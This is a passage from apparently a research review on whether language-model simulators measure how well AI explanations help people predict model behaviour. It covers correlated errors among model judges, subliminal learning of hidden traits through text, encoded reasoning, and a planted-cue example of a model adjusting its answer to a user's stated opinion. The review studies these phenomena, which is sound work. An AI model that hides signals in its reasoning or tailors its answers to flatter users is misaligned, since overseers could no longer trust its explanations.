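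The adjustment also depends on whose predictions define leakage. Three of the researchers took the simulator's place for 600 items, and their results were only moderately similar to T5's. T5 put 214 items in the non-leaking group, but people could predict the answer from the explanation alone for 87 of them. The explanation turned T5's wrong prediction into a right one on 159 of the 600 items, but it did the same for people on only 50 of those. On another 104, it made no difference to people, often because they could predict the answer from the question alone.

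Some of this disagreement comes from the study design, in which no annotator saw the same item both with and without its explanation, so each human gain compares two people. The results also show that people sometimes have a stronger task prior than the model. T5 was weak enough that people could often answer an item without the explanation when T5 could not, and explanations that helped T5 on those items did not help them.

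### Where people and models would differ

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that it is hard to make sure people predict a model's behaviour from its explanation and not from their own knowledge of the world. They give this as a reason to measure faithfulness in other ways too. Because people may take the same shortcut, a simulator that takes it is not necessarily a poor substitute for them. Most people can tell whether a film review is favourable, and if they predicted the classifier's output by judging the review themselves, a simulator that did the same would be a fairly good stand-in for them. The 2026 study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether people would have used the explanations more than the simulators did.

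The shortcut makes model simulators differ from people where the two know different things. Mayne and colleagues give an example from Chen and colleagues' study, in which the explanation gives a pea's weight as one gram. To predict whether the explained model will answer that a dollar bill weighs the same, the reader also has to know that the model takes the bill to weigh one gram. A model simulator has probably learned that figure in training, but few people know it. With the same explanation, the simulator could then predict a yes, while a person would have to guess.

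Subtracting the simulator's accuracy without an explanation does not remove this difference. With film reviews, prior knowledge raises that baseline and leaves less to gain. With the pea, knowing the weight of a dollar bill may be of little use until the explanation gives the explained model's estimate for the pea, so the simulator's knowledge makes its gain larger. A study could correctly find that the explanation was very helpful to the simulator, even though it would not be very helpful to most people.

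Mayne and colleagues try to avoid such gaps by choosing counterfactuals close to the original question. In most of their datasets, the two questions describe real records, such as those of two patients, that differ in at most two features. The explained model also explains its own answer to one of the questions, whereas the 2026 study used other methods to explain its classifiers' predictions. The gains were 3.8 to 10.8 points, compared with one to three points for concepts in the classifier tests. The studies differ in too many ways to say which difference caused the larger gains, but the shortcut evidently does not remove all the benefit of explanations.

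To test how much of the benefit depends on the explained model's own account of itself, they also replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations achieved between 30% and 36% of the possible improvement, depending on the family, and the replacements achieved between 28% and 33%. At least 88% of the benefit remained in every family. The simulators were using the explanations, but mostly for reasoning that another model could have supplied. A person who would have thought of that reasoning unaided would gain little from reading it, though someone who doesn't know the subject may gain much more.

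## Does the result depend on which model is the simulator?

The size of the benefit depends on which model is the simulator. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations on five models, and all five predicted better on average with the explanations, but the two strongest gained less than half as much as the other three. The improvement in all five is weaker evidence than the same result from five independent readers would be, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

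### Five simulators in one experiment

The 18 explained models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They answered two-choice questions from seven datasets. Six of the datasets consist of records, such as those of patients who may have heart disease or employees who may soon leave. The questions in the seventh, Moral Machines, are about whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should swerve. Each dataset supplied 1,000 question pairs, each with an original and a counterfactual.

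Three of the simulators were open models of 20 to 32 billion parameters: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. The other two, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, were stronger commercial models. Mayne and colleagues score explanations by *normalized simulatability gain*, which divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

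If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the score is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 0.30, so the explanation has reduced prediction errors by 30%. A negative score means predictions got worse.

Averaged over the five simulators, scores ranged from 11.0% for Qwen3-0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma-3-4B. The smallest models scored lowest, but scores showed no clear trend with size beyond a modest size, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 28.4%. Scores varied more between datasets than between models, averaging 42.8% on diabetes records and 6.0% on Moral Machines, where Gemma-3-12B's explanations made predictions considerably worse (−30.4%).

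The division makes the score depend on how predictable the explained model already is. In one case reported in *Self-CTRL*, training a model to follow its own stated rules raised the simulator's accuracy without explanations from 73.0% to 78.5%. If accuracy with them had stayed at, say, 85%, the normalized gain would have fallen from 44% to 30%, although the explanations were no less accurate.

### Stronger simulators gained less

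Mayne and colleagues break down the results by simulator in the appendix to their paper. All figures are percentages, and the normalized gains are calculated from the accuracies. A *false change* is a prediction that the explained model's answer will change when it stays the same.

| Simulator | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalized gain | False changes without | False changes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
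| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 76.9 | 34 | 38.8 | 20.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 77.8 | 33 | 35.4 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2 | 79.5 | 36 | 29.9 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 | 83.2 | 24 | 21.0 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 | 84.2 | 23 | 17.2 | 11.8 |

The open models gained about 11 or 12 percentage points and the commercial ones about 5. Normalizing narrows this difference but doesn't remove it. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that none of their simulators was among the strongest available, so a stronger one might have gained even less.

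Much of the gain came from a drop in false changes, where the simulator predicted a new answer but the answer stayed the same. Without an explanation, the open models made this error in 30% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations roughly halved that rate. If the models being explained kept their answer on two thirds of the pairs, the drop would add about 12.3 points to Qwen3-32B's accuracy. That is slightly more than its whole gain, so it would have become no better at predicting real changes.

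Mayne and colleagues interpret this as explanations correcting a bias in the simulators, but people may not have that bias. Participants in Hong and Roth's StrategyQA study tended to expect the same answer when the new question was close to the original, and most of the pairs here differ in only one or two features. Readers who already expect no change don't need an explanation to correct them, so people could gain less than the open models did.

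The commercial simulators were tested on about 20,000 pairs each and the open ones on 122,000 each. The counts for individual explained models suggest that the commercial simulators' pairs came only from the three GPT-5 models. GPT-5 mini was therefore partly predicting itself, which may have raised its accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash was not predicting itself and did slightly better, so the difference between commercial and open simulators probably comes mostly from ability.

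A weaker simulator also gained more from explanations on StrategyQA, but this isn't a general rule. In Poché and colleagues' classifier tests, explanations lowered the scores of Llama-3.1-8B. Explanations can even seem helpful with one simulator and harmful with another. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, trained explanations helped weak simulators and misled strong ones. They did both through confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

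Mayne and colleagues also checked whether the simulators rank the 18 explained models in the same order. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.75, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.69 between pairs of simulators. For groups of four simulators W was 0.95, but this figure is inflated because any two groups of four drawn from five simulators share three members. Most of the changes in order were near the middle of the ranking, where the models' scores were too close to separate.

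Only language models made predictions in this experiment, although Mayne, Kang and colleagues, in a summary for the forum LessWrong, describe their measure as testing whether explanations "help people predict" a model's behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how much a person would gain, and we can't estimate this from the trend across simulators because we don't know where people would fall on it. Someone with no medical training, for example, might predict a model's diagnoses worse than Qwen3-32B does but make far fewer false changes.

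### When all five are wrong

In one Moral Machines question, GPT-5.2 must choose between continuing straight, which kills four men, and swerving, which kills four women. It continues straight. Its explanation is that the numbers are equal and it follows a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women are swapped, it swerves. The explanation would probably mislead both people and models about the second choice.

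Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators make the wrong prediction after reading it. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The definition doesn't require any simulator to have been right without the explanation, so all five might have got some of these cases wrong anyway.

Other shared errors may come from chance in the explained model's answers. Mayne and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B the same questions repeatedly and calculated how well a simulator could do if it always predicted their most likely answer. Its normalized gain would be 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, which corresponds to being wrong on about 6.4% and 2.6% of the pairs. All five real simulators were wrong together on 7.4% and 6.2% of the pairs. Chance could therefore account for most of the shared errors for Qwen3-32B,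 but for less than half of those for Gemma-3-27B.

### How many readers are five models worth?

For GPT-5.2, the simulators were wrong on 18% of predictions on average, even with the explanation. If the five simulators' errors were independent, all five would be wrong on about 0.02% of the pairs (0.18⁵). They were all wrong on 7.7%, so their errors clearly tend to fall on the same pairs.

A formula from survey statistics converts such overlap into an effective number of readers. If *n* readers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, then:

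effective number of readers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the errors of any two models was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent readers. Five such models would be equivalent to 1.95, and no number of them could be equivalent to more than 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

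Kohli's models were not predicting another model's answers, and errors on that task could overlap more or less. Mayne and colleagues don't report the correlation for their simulators, but their figures for GPT-5.2 set a lower limit. Any two simulators must both be wrong at least as often as all five are, which is 7.7% of the time. If they are equally accurate, two with independent errors would both be wrong on 0.18 × 0.18 of the pairs, or 3.2%. The correlation is then at least:

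(0.077 − 0.032) ÷ (0.18 × 0.82) ≈ 0.30

The five simulators are therefore worth at most 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.30), or about 2.3 independent readers.

Part of this overlap is legitimate, because a misleading explanation should mislead everyone. Five people reading the same explanations would also share errors. But a habit common to language models would produce the same overlap, and only testing readers without that habit can distinguish the two causes.

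People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors on Kohli's task. Panels of ten labels sampled from the human annotations were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent readers, depending on the dataset. But the comparison favours people, because the correct answer was the one most people gave, so a mistake that most people make doesn't count as an error.

Adding models brings little improvement. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on the same kind of data and found them worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes. Together, the models did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people at reproducing the full spread of human answers, including minority opinions. This second comparison is more relevant if a panel is supposed to stand in for human readers, who often disagree about what an explanation implies.

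Choosing different models helps more. Li and colleagues found that replacing at most two members of a five- or seven-model panel could raise diversity by 25% to 56%, and accuracy also rose slightly. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. A study that picks the strongest simulators may therefore get several that duplicate one another.

Studies of a wider range of models reached similar conclusions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*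 (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and also found that mistakes become more alike as models get more capable.

It is less clear how much a study gains by using simulators from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 model judges on product data and found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models in different families. In Kohli's panel the difference was only about 0.05, and the most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

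### A simulator that resembles the explained model

These shared mistakes can also give a model simulator an advantage over people. Suppose the explained model answers 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and the simulator predicts its answers by answering the questions itself, also with 80% accuracy. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64% of the questions. Both are wrong on another 4%, and they pick the same wrong option on a third of those. The simulator's predictions are then correct about 65% of the time.

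Now suppose that the two models tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 12% and both right on 72%. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, as Kim and colleagues' models did, the predictions are correct about 79% of the time. The extra 14 points require no understanding of the explained model. A person who knew the subject equally well but made different mistakes would not get them.

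*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also uses normalized simulatability gain, and it tells its simulator not to answer the question itself. A similar instruction did not help in Poché and colleagues' tests, so this one may not remove the advantage.

One model tested by Mayne and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B, did not resemble the simulators. It gives the same answer to nearly every question in a dataset, which none of them would do. In an extra test on the six Qwen models, three simulators first saw only the counterfactual, without the explained model's original answer. They predicted Qwen3-0.6B poorly, but their predictions improved more for it than for the other five models once they saw its original answer and explanation. In the usual test, where simulators see the original answer from the start, Qwen3-0.6B had the smallest gain of all 18 models. An unusual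 model can thus be hard to predict at first but easy once a reader has seen one of its answers, with the explanation adding little.

A simulator might also follow explanations more easily when they come from a similar model. Goel and colleagues found a related effect in models that judge whether answers are correct. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to receive higher scores, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

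Four of Mayne and colleagues' five simulators were also among the explained models, so a bias towards explanations from a simulator's own family could have affected their main results. They checked for this by comparing scores within and across families. Gemma-3-27B seemed to favour explanations from Gemma models, the two OpenAI simulators showed no preference for GPT-5 models, and Gemini models scored relatively low when Gemini 3 Flash was the simulator. Mayne and colleagues concluded that any bias was marginal for their purpose of showing that the gains are positive.

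They were stricter when they compared a model's own explanations with ones written by a model from another family, where the difference was only 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain. According to the main text, they excluded simulators from the families of both the explained model and the model that wrote the explanation. If Claude explained an answer by GPT-5.2, for example, neither GPT-5 mini nor gpt-oss-20b could be the simulator.

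The formula in the appendix differs from this description. For borrowed explanations, it excludes only simulators from the writer's family, so GPT-5 mini could predict GPT-5.2 from Claude's explanation. If simulators are better at predicting models that resemble them, this would give borrowed explanations an unfair advantage, and the lead of a model's own explanations would be larger than reported. The effect could also go the other way for some families, because excluding a weak simulator from only one side of the comparison raises that side's average. This ambiguity doesn't affect the results for the Claude models, because none of the simulators was a Claude model. The Claude models' own explanations scored 30.2%, and borrowed ones scored 28.0%.

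A simulator unrelated to the explained model is still more like it than a person is. In their study of Wikipedia questions, Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini Llama 3's chains of thought and had it predict other models' answers. The average gain was 18.2 percentage points, compared with 24.0 when it predicted Llama 3's own answers, so about three quarters of the benefit carried over to models from other companies.

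A simulator resembles the explained model most closely when the two are the same model. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other, using the same data the other had learned from. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. A simulator trained on some 24,000 examples about the explained model evidently has less need to resemble it. Most simulators get no such training, so resemblance could still help them.

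### How CHIVE chose and checked its simulator

CHIVE, an automated test by Karvonen and colleagues, depends less on models in one way, because it measures the effects of edits directly. An agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour in the replies of the model being explained, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30.

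The simulator judges claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the researchers counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false only if it was at most 15. A model still classifies each response, but it answers the same yes/no question before and after the edit.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the simulator for the main results. It had also helped to choose which experiments became claims, and its predecessor had run them, so it might have found the claims unusually easy to judge. Karvonen and colleagues therefore repeated the test for Gemma-3-27B with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The score is the probability that a simulator rates a true claim above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5:

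| What the simulator could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Answers to questions about internal activity | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Descriptions of internal activity in words | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Labelled features of internal activity | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Opus 4.8 when given only the conversation, so there is no sign that Opus benefited from helping to prepare the claims. No tool helped any of the three models. Two of the tools made Gemini much worse, but the tools had almost no effect on Opus or GPT-5.5, so a study using only Gemini would have reached a different conclusion from one using only Opus or GPT-5.5.

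The researchers also varied the number of tool calls and had another model, Claude Fable 5, try overnight to improve the prompts. Neither helped. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one model or a badly worded prompt, but all three simulators could share a weakness, and no people took the test. The tools did change Opus's verdict on 8% to 16% of claims, usually to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. With the descriptions in words, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

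## Can a model find cues in an explanation that people cannot use?

An explanation may help a model simulator more than a person, even if both know the same facts. The text may be too long, dense or technical for most people to follow, although they could understand it with more time, a summary or an expert's help. Its wording may also correlate with what the explained model will do next without having any meaning that a person would recognise, in which case these aids could not help people use it.

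Several studies have found that people struggle with long chains of thought. There is also good evidence that text can carry signals with no readable meaning, but nearly all of it comes from models trained on the text. No published study seems to have shown that a simulator predicts better because of such signals in an explanation it has read but not trained on.

### How well people follow a model's reasoning

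Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had 100 people, in four groups of 25, rate reasoning about questions on the timing of events. One group read the raw chain of thought of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The other groups read summaries of R1's reasoning in under 100 words, explanations of it written afterwards, or correct reasoning generated by an algorithm. R1's raw reasoning scored about 3.4 out of 5 on questions such as whether readers could follow each step, while the other three kinds of text scored above 4.2 on every question. Readers also found the raw reasoning more mentally demanding, rating it 4.65, compared with 2.9 or less for the others.

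R1's reasoning was nevertheless the best training material for three of the four small models the researchers fine-tuned. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights over many examples, so this result doesn't show that models understand the reasoning better when they read it. The participants also rated the reasoning without having to predict anything from it, and a text that is tiring to read can still contain the information a reader needs. The high ratings for the summaries suggest that much of the difficulty came from length and clutter, which people can overcome with help.

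*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested understanding more directly. The researchers took reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on school mathematics problems, removed one sentence at a time, and recorded whether the model then changed a later step. For each of 50 such steps, 80 people with university degrees had to pick which of four earlier sentences had changed the step when removed. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking longer over a question did not help. On half the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only 40% of the time.

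In one question, the task is to identify which earlier sentence led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model starts planning what to find first. The sentence doesn't mention the length of the sprints, so a reader who looks for the source of the information will miss this kind of influence. The obvious choice for that reader is an earlier sentence that gives the length.

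But a reader can miss all these links and still predict the model's answers. Removing a sentence changed a later sentence but not necessarily the final answer, and the models had solved every problem correctly. The main study had only human participants, so it doesn't show whether a model simulator would have done better.

### People and models reading the same text

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) showed people and language models the same harmful requests and chains of thought from the explained model, and asked them to predict whether each final reply would be safe or unsafe. This can be hard because a model may reason that a request is illegal and then comply anyway. The human readers were seven computer science graduate students, and the model readers included GPT-4.1. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier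 that used the explained model's internal activity instead of its text.

The probe did better than both the people and the language models on the 60 test cases that all of them judged. Students who could study 100 labelled examples first did worse than those who could not. Interviews showed that the students with examples had picked up on misleading features, such as the length of the reasoning and its transition words. One student estimated that studying the examples properly would have taken 20 hours.

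With seven people and 60 cases, the study is too small to rank people against language models unless the difference is large. The larger tests, which had no human readers, give some evidence about hidden cues. On one set of harmful requests, the probe had an F1 score of 69 out of 100, GPT-4.1-nano had 52, and a text classifier trained for the task had 44. If the wording had contained a strong, easily learned signal that people overlook, the text classifier should have found it, though it could have missed a subtler one.

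Other studies compare how people and models judge reasoning. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), seven people and GPT-5 sorted 84 passages of reasoning into eight types of operation, with three people judging each passage. GPT-5 chose the same label as the human majority for 64 of the 84 (a kappa of 0.715). The study left out passages longer than 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so this agreement shows little about texts that are hard because they are long.

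*ReFIne* (2025), a study of how to train models to write more structured reasoning, had Claude Opus and people judge which of two chains of thought was easier to follow. Opus called it a tie in 39.5% to 52% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, while people did so in 0.9%. People preferred the structured version 52.4% of the time and the ordinary one 46.7%. Because this split is nearly even, many of their choices may have been close to arbitrary, and people and Opus may have differed mainly in how willing they were to call a tie.

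Researchers also measure legibility without human readers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether a weaker model can continue a partial chain of thought, and *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) has models guess the final answer from a truncated chain. A text could score well on both measures and still be exhausting for a person to read.

### Signals with no readable meaning

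The strongest evidence that text can carry information people cannot read comes from *subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires a trait by training on text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues, who first reported it in 2025, told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed any replies that referred to the trait and trained a student, another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

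Nothing in the number lists looks like a preference for owls. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), a teacher model with a preference for owls has to continue the series 988, 86, 218, 192, 483. It repeats the five numbers in a different order, then in another.

Gisler and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary prose, which is much closer to an explanation than a list of numbers is. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A second model discarded any paraphrase that did not closely preserve the meaning. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases named dolphins as their favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than students trained on paraphrases by a neutral teacher. The increase was 18 points even when the original sentences insulted dolphins. It was 11 points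 for eagles and under 4 for the other three animals.

So the choice of words can carry a trait even when the content seems unchanged. It is uncertain whether the meaning stayed the same, because language models made that judgment and people inspected only some of the paraphrases. Human judges might have noticed differences in tone that the models missed.

The effect can occur between unrelated models, but it is usually much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared students with controls whose teacher had no preference. When teacher and student started as the same small Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any control did, typically by 35 points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, which has a different architecture, these figures fell to 14% and about 2.5 points. If simulators can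 use such signals at all, the risk is probably greatest when the simulator and the explained model are closely related.

### Does reading the text have the same effect?

A simulator normally reads an explanation without updating its weights. A student, by contrast, trains on thousands of examples, so a signal too faint to notice in one of them can add up.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, show how faint it can be. They trained a simple classifier to tell number lists by a panda-loving teacher from lists by an ordinary one. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, although students trained on the panda lists did come to prefer pandas. Suppose that 0.53 reflects a real difference and that the classifier's ratings follow a bell curve. The score for telling *n* independent lists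 from one teacher apart from *n* lists from the other would then be:

score = Φ(0.075 × √*n*)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The score is 0.53 for one list, 0.77 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,000. Each student trained on 10,000 lists, whereas a simulator usually has one explanation.

Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal is spread across the whole dataset. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping only how often each number occurred. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A single explanation reveals very little about how often a model uses particular words.

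Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tried to recover the teacher's instruction from the number lists. In principle this is possible, because no other instruction makes the lists as probable:

average surprise at the lists = randomness in the teacher's replies + mismatch between the candidate instruction and the real one

The first term is the same for every candidate, and the mismatch is zero only for the real instruction. The method that worked best replaces the instruction with adjustable vectors, tunes them to maximize the probability that the teacher's base model assigns to the lists, and then has that model put the vectors into words. This method identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts.

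GPT-5.4-mini was much less successful. It saw examples from the lists and the scores of earlier guesses, proposed new instructions over many rounds, and never named the animal in 20 attempts. For lists from a cat-loving teacher, it suggested "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver." This experiment is the closest of these to what a simulator does. It suggests that a model that only reads may not detect a signal that a model can learn from. However, GPT-5.4-mini was not related to the teacher, and it had to name the trait, while a signal could influence a reader that cannot name it.

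There is some evidence that models can be influenced by cues people cannot use. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Zur and colleagues in which prompting a model with the number 087 could make it favour owls, with no training. But according to *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026), a small Llama model had such links between numbers and animals for owls, eagles and wolves but not for cats, dogs or dolphins.

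Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested whether links between animals and numbers work in both directions. For example, if telling a model to love owls makes a certain number more likely, telling it to love that number might also make owls more likely. Across 18 animals, the average correlation was 0.11 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.08 in one with 70 billion, so the link accounts for about 1% of the variation. Two Qwen models showed no positive link. The prompts also told the model to love the number and think about it all the time, which no simulator prompt does with the wording of an explanation.

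These results make it unlikely that a simulator gains much from subliminal signals in a single explanation by an unrelated model, but they don't rule out other cues in the wording. For example, a model may phrase its reasoning differently when it is about to change its answer, and a simulator trained on a lot of similar text might recognise the pattern.

### Separating meaning from wording

Paraphrasing an explanation can test whether it contains cues that only a model can use. If the explanation helps through its meaning, a good paraphrase should help just as much. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used this test on a model's own reasoning. A second model, which had not seen the question, reworded the beginning of each chain of thought, and the first model continued from there and answered. They left the end unchanged because it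 usually states the answer. Accuracy stayed about the same on nearly all of the eight multiple-choice tasks.

The result is reassuring because the reader in this test was the explained model itself, which should be the best placed to use any private meaning in its own wording. But the evidence is weaker than it seems. On seven of the eight tasks, the entire chain of thought raised accuracy by less than 5 points or lowered it, so paraphrasing had little benefit to remove. Only the algebra problems, where accuracy rose from 28% to 43%, left much room for a loss. The model also wrote the rest of the reasoning in its own words, so it could have restored whatever the paraphrase removed.

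The chains of thought in that study averaged four sentences, and current reasoning models write much longer ones. Researchers have since deliberately trained models to encode their reasoning, and a paraphrase measure in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) consistently flags such a model. This shows that the measure can detect hidden content, but not that ordinary explanations contain any.

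Two studies of model simulators offer indirect evidence. In one, by Mayne and colleagues, simulators kept most of their gain from explanations when another model's explanations replaced the originals. Cues specific to the explained model's wording therefore contributed little, unless the replacements contained cues of their own. But wording habits that many language models share would remain in the replacements, and a simulator may recognize those habits better than a person does.

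Hong and Roth's study of Wikipedia questions, by contrast, suggests that a model can use cues that people cannot. GPT-5-mini gained much less from quoted evidence after a language model had rewritten it in fluent prose. But GPT-5-mini may have used the exact quotation to find the right place in the passage, which people could do too, or the rewriting may have lost information.

### A test with both kinds of reader

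To settle the question, people and model simulators would have to predict the same answers from an original explanation and from a paraphrase that people judge equivalent. No published study seems to have done this. Accuracy without an explanation is the same for both versions, so it cancels out, and the part of a reader's gain that depends on wording is:

wording effect = accuracy with the original − accuracy with the paraphrase

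Here is a possible outcome, with invented numbers:

| Reader | No explanation | Original | Paraphrase | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 71% | 71% | 0 points |
| Model simulator | 70% | 82% | 75% | 7 points |

The model gains 12 points from the original explanation, twice as much as people do, so a study that used only the model would have overstated how much the explanation helps people. Seven of the model's 12 points disappear when the wording changes, which means they did not come from the meaning. The model may handle phrasing typical of language models more reliably, so the loss need not involve a hidden code.

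If the model also scored 82% with the paraphrase, its advantage would have to come from something the paraphrase didn't change. That could be content that people failed to follow, which the researchers could check by giving people more time or a summary. It could also be the order or length of the points, so some of the paraphrases should change these too. If people and the model both did worse with the paraphrase, the rewording most likely lost some of the meaning.

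The choice of paraphraser matters because the paraphrases in Gisler and colleagues' experiment carried the trait of the model that wrote them. The explained model and closely related models should therefore not write the paraphrases, and human writers would be safest. The judges should also say what answer each version implies for the counterfactual, since two texts can seem equivalent but differ on the one detail that the prediction depends on.

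Human readers would be the main expense. If different people read each version and are right about 75% of the time, detecting a 5-point drop in accuracy with 80% probability takes about 1,200 predictions per version. At the 60 cents per judgment that Chen and colleagues paid, two versions would cost roughly $1,400, plus the cost of writing and checking the paraphrases. The real figure would be somewhat higher because the predictions would not be fully independent.

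## What happens when explanations are trained to suit a model simulator?

Training a model to write explanations that suit a model simulator can make those explanations reveal much more about what influenced its answers. It is still unknown whether they help people predict the model better. The nearest evidence comes from two experiments in which people judged whether an answer was correct. In one, training a model to write mathematical solutions that convinced a small model kept the solutions easy for people to check. In the other, training a model against a stand-in for human judges led people to accept more wrong answers, although critics blame much of this on bugs in the code.

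Chen and colleagues suggested this kind of training in 2023, through self-training or reinforcement learning, because they had found that GPT-4 was a good substitute for human simulators. They doubted that training on human approval would work as well, because explanations people found plausible were no better for predicting the model's behavior.

### Counterfactual simulation training

Hase and Potts turned the proposal into a method they call counterfactual simulation training. In their main experiments, the original question contains a planted cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours answer B, and the counterfactual is the same question without the cue. The simulator has to work out what the explained model would answer if the cue were absent. The method has five steps, and the last four repeat for up to six rounds:

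1. **Make pairs of questions.** The researchers add cues to about 1,000 two-option questions. They train on six kinds of cue and keep six others for testing.
2. **Run the explained model.** It answers both questions and writes a chain of thought for each.
3. **Score the chain of thought.** The simulator predicts the counterfactual answer from the original question, answer and chain of thought. The chain of thought passes if the prediction is correct. A second prediction, made without the chain of thought, shows whether it helped.
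4. **Rewrite the failures.** An untrained copy of the explained model sees both questions and both answers, and rewrites the original reasoning. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that passes.
5. **Train on good and bad examples.** Training makes the chains of thought that passed more likely and those that failed less likely. Examples where the chain of thought changed the simulator's prediction count more.

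In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. The explained model, gpt-oss-120b, answers no, but it answers yes when she doesn't give her opinion. Before training, its chain of thought justifies the no by calling eating the doughnut a minor offence. After training, the chain of thought first argues for yes, then continues, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." A simulator that reads this can tell that the answer would have been yes without her opinion.

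Hase and Potts also trained on general counterfactuals. A language model writes these by making changes such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. They looked for questions on which the simulator and the explained model disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator could not succeed by giving its own answer. Rewriting failed more often on these counterfactuals, so the explained model wrote 16 chains of thought per question instead of one.

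### Measuring whether the simulator detects a cue

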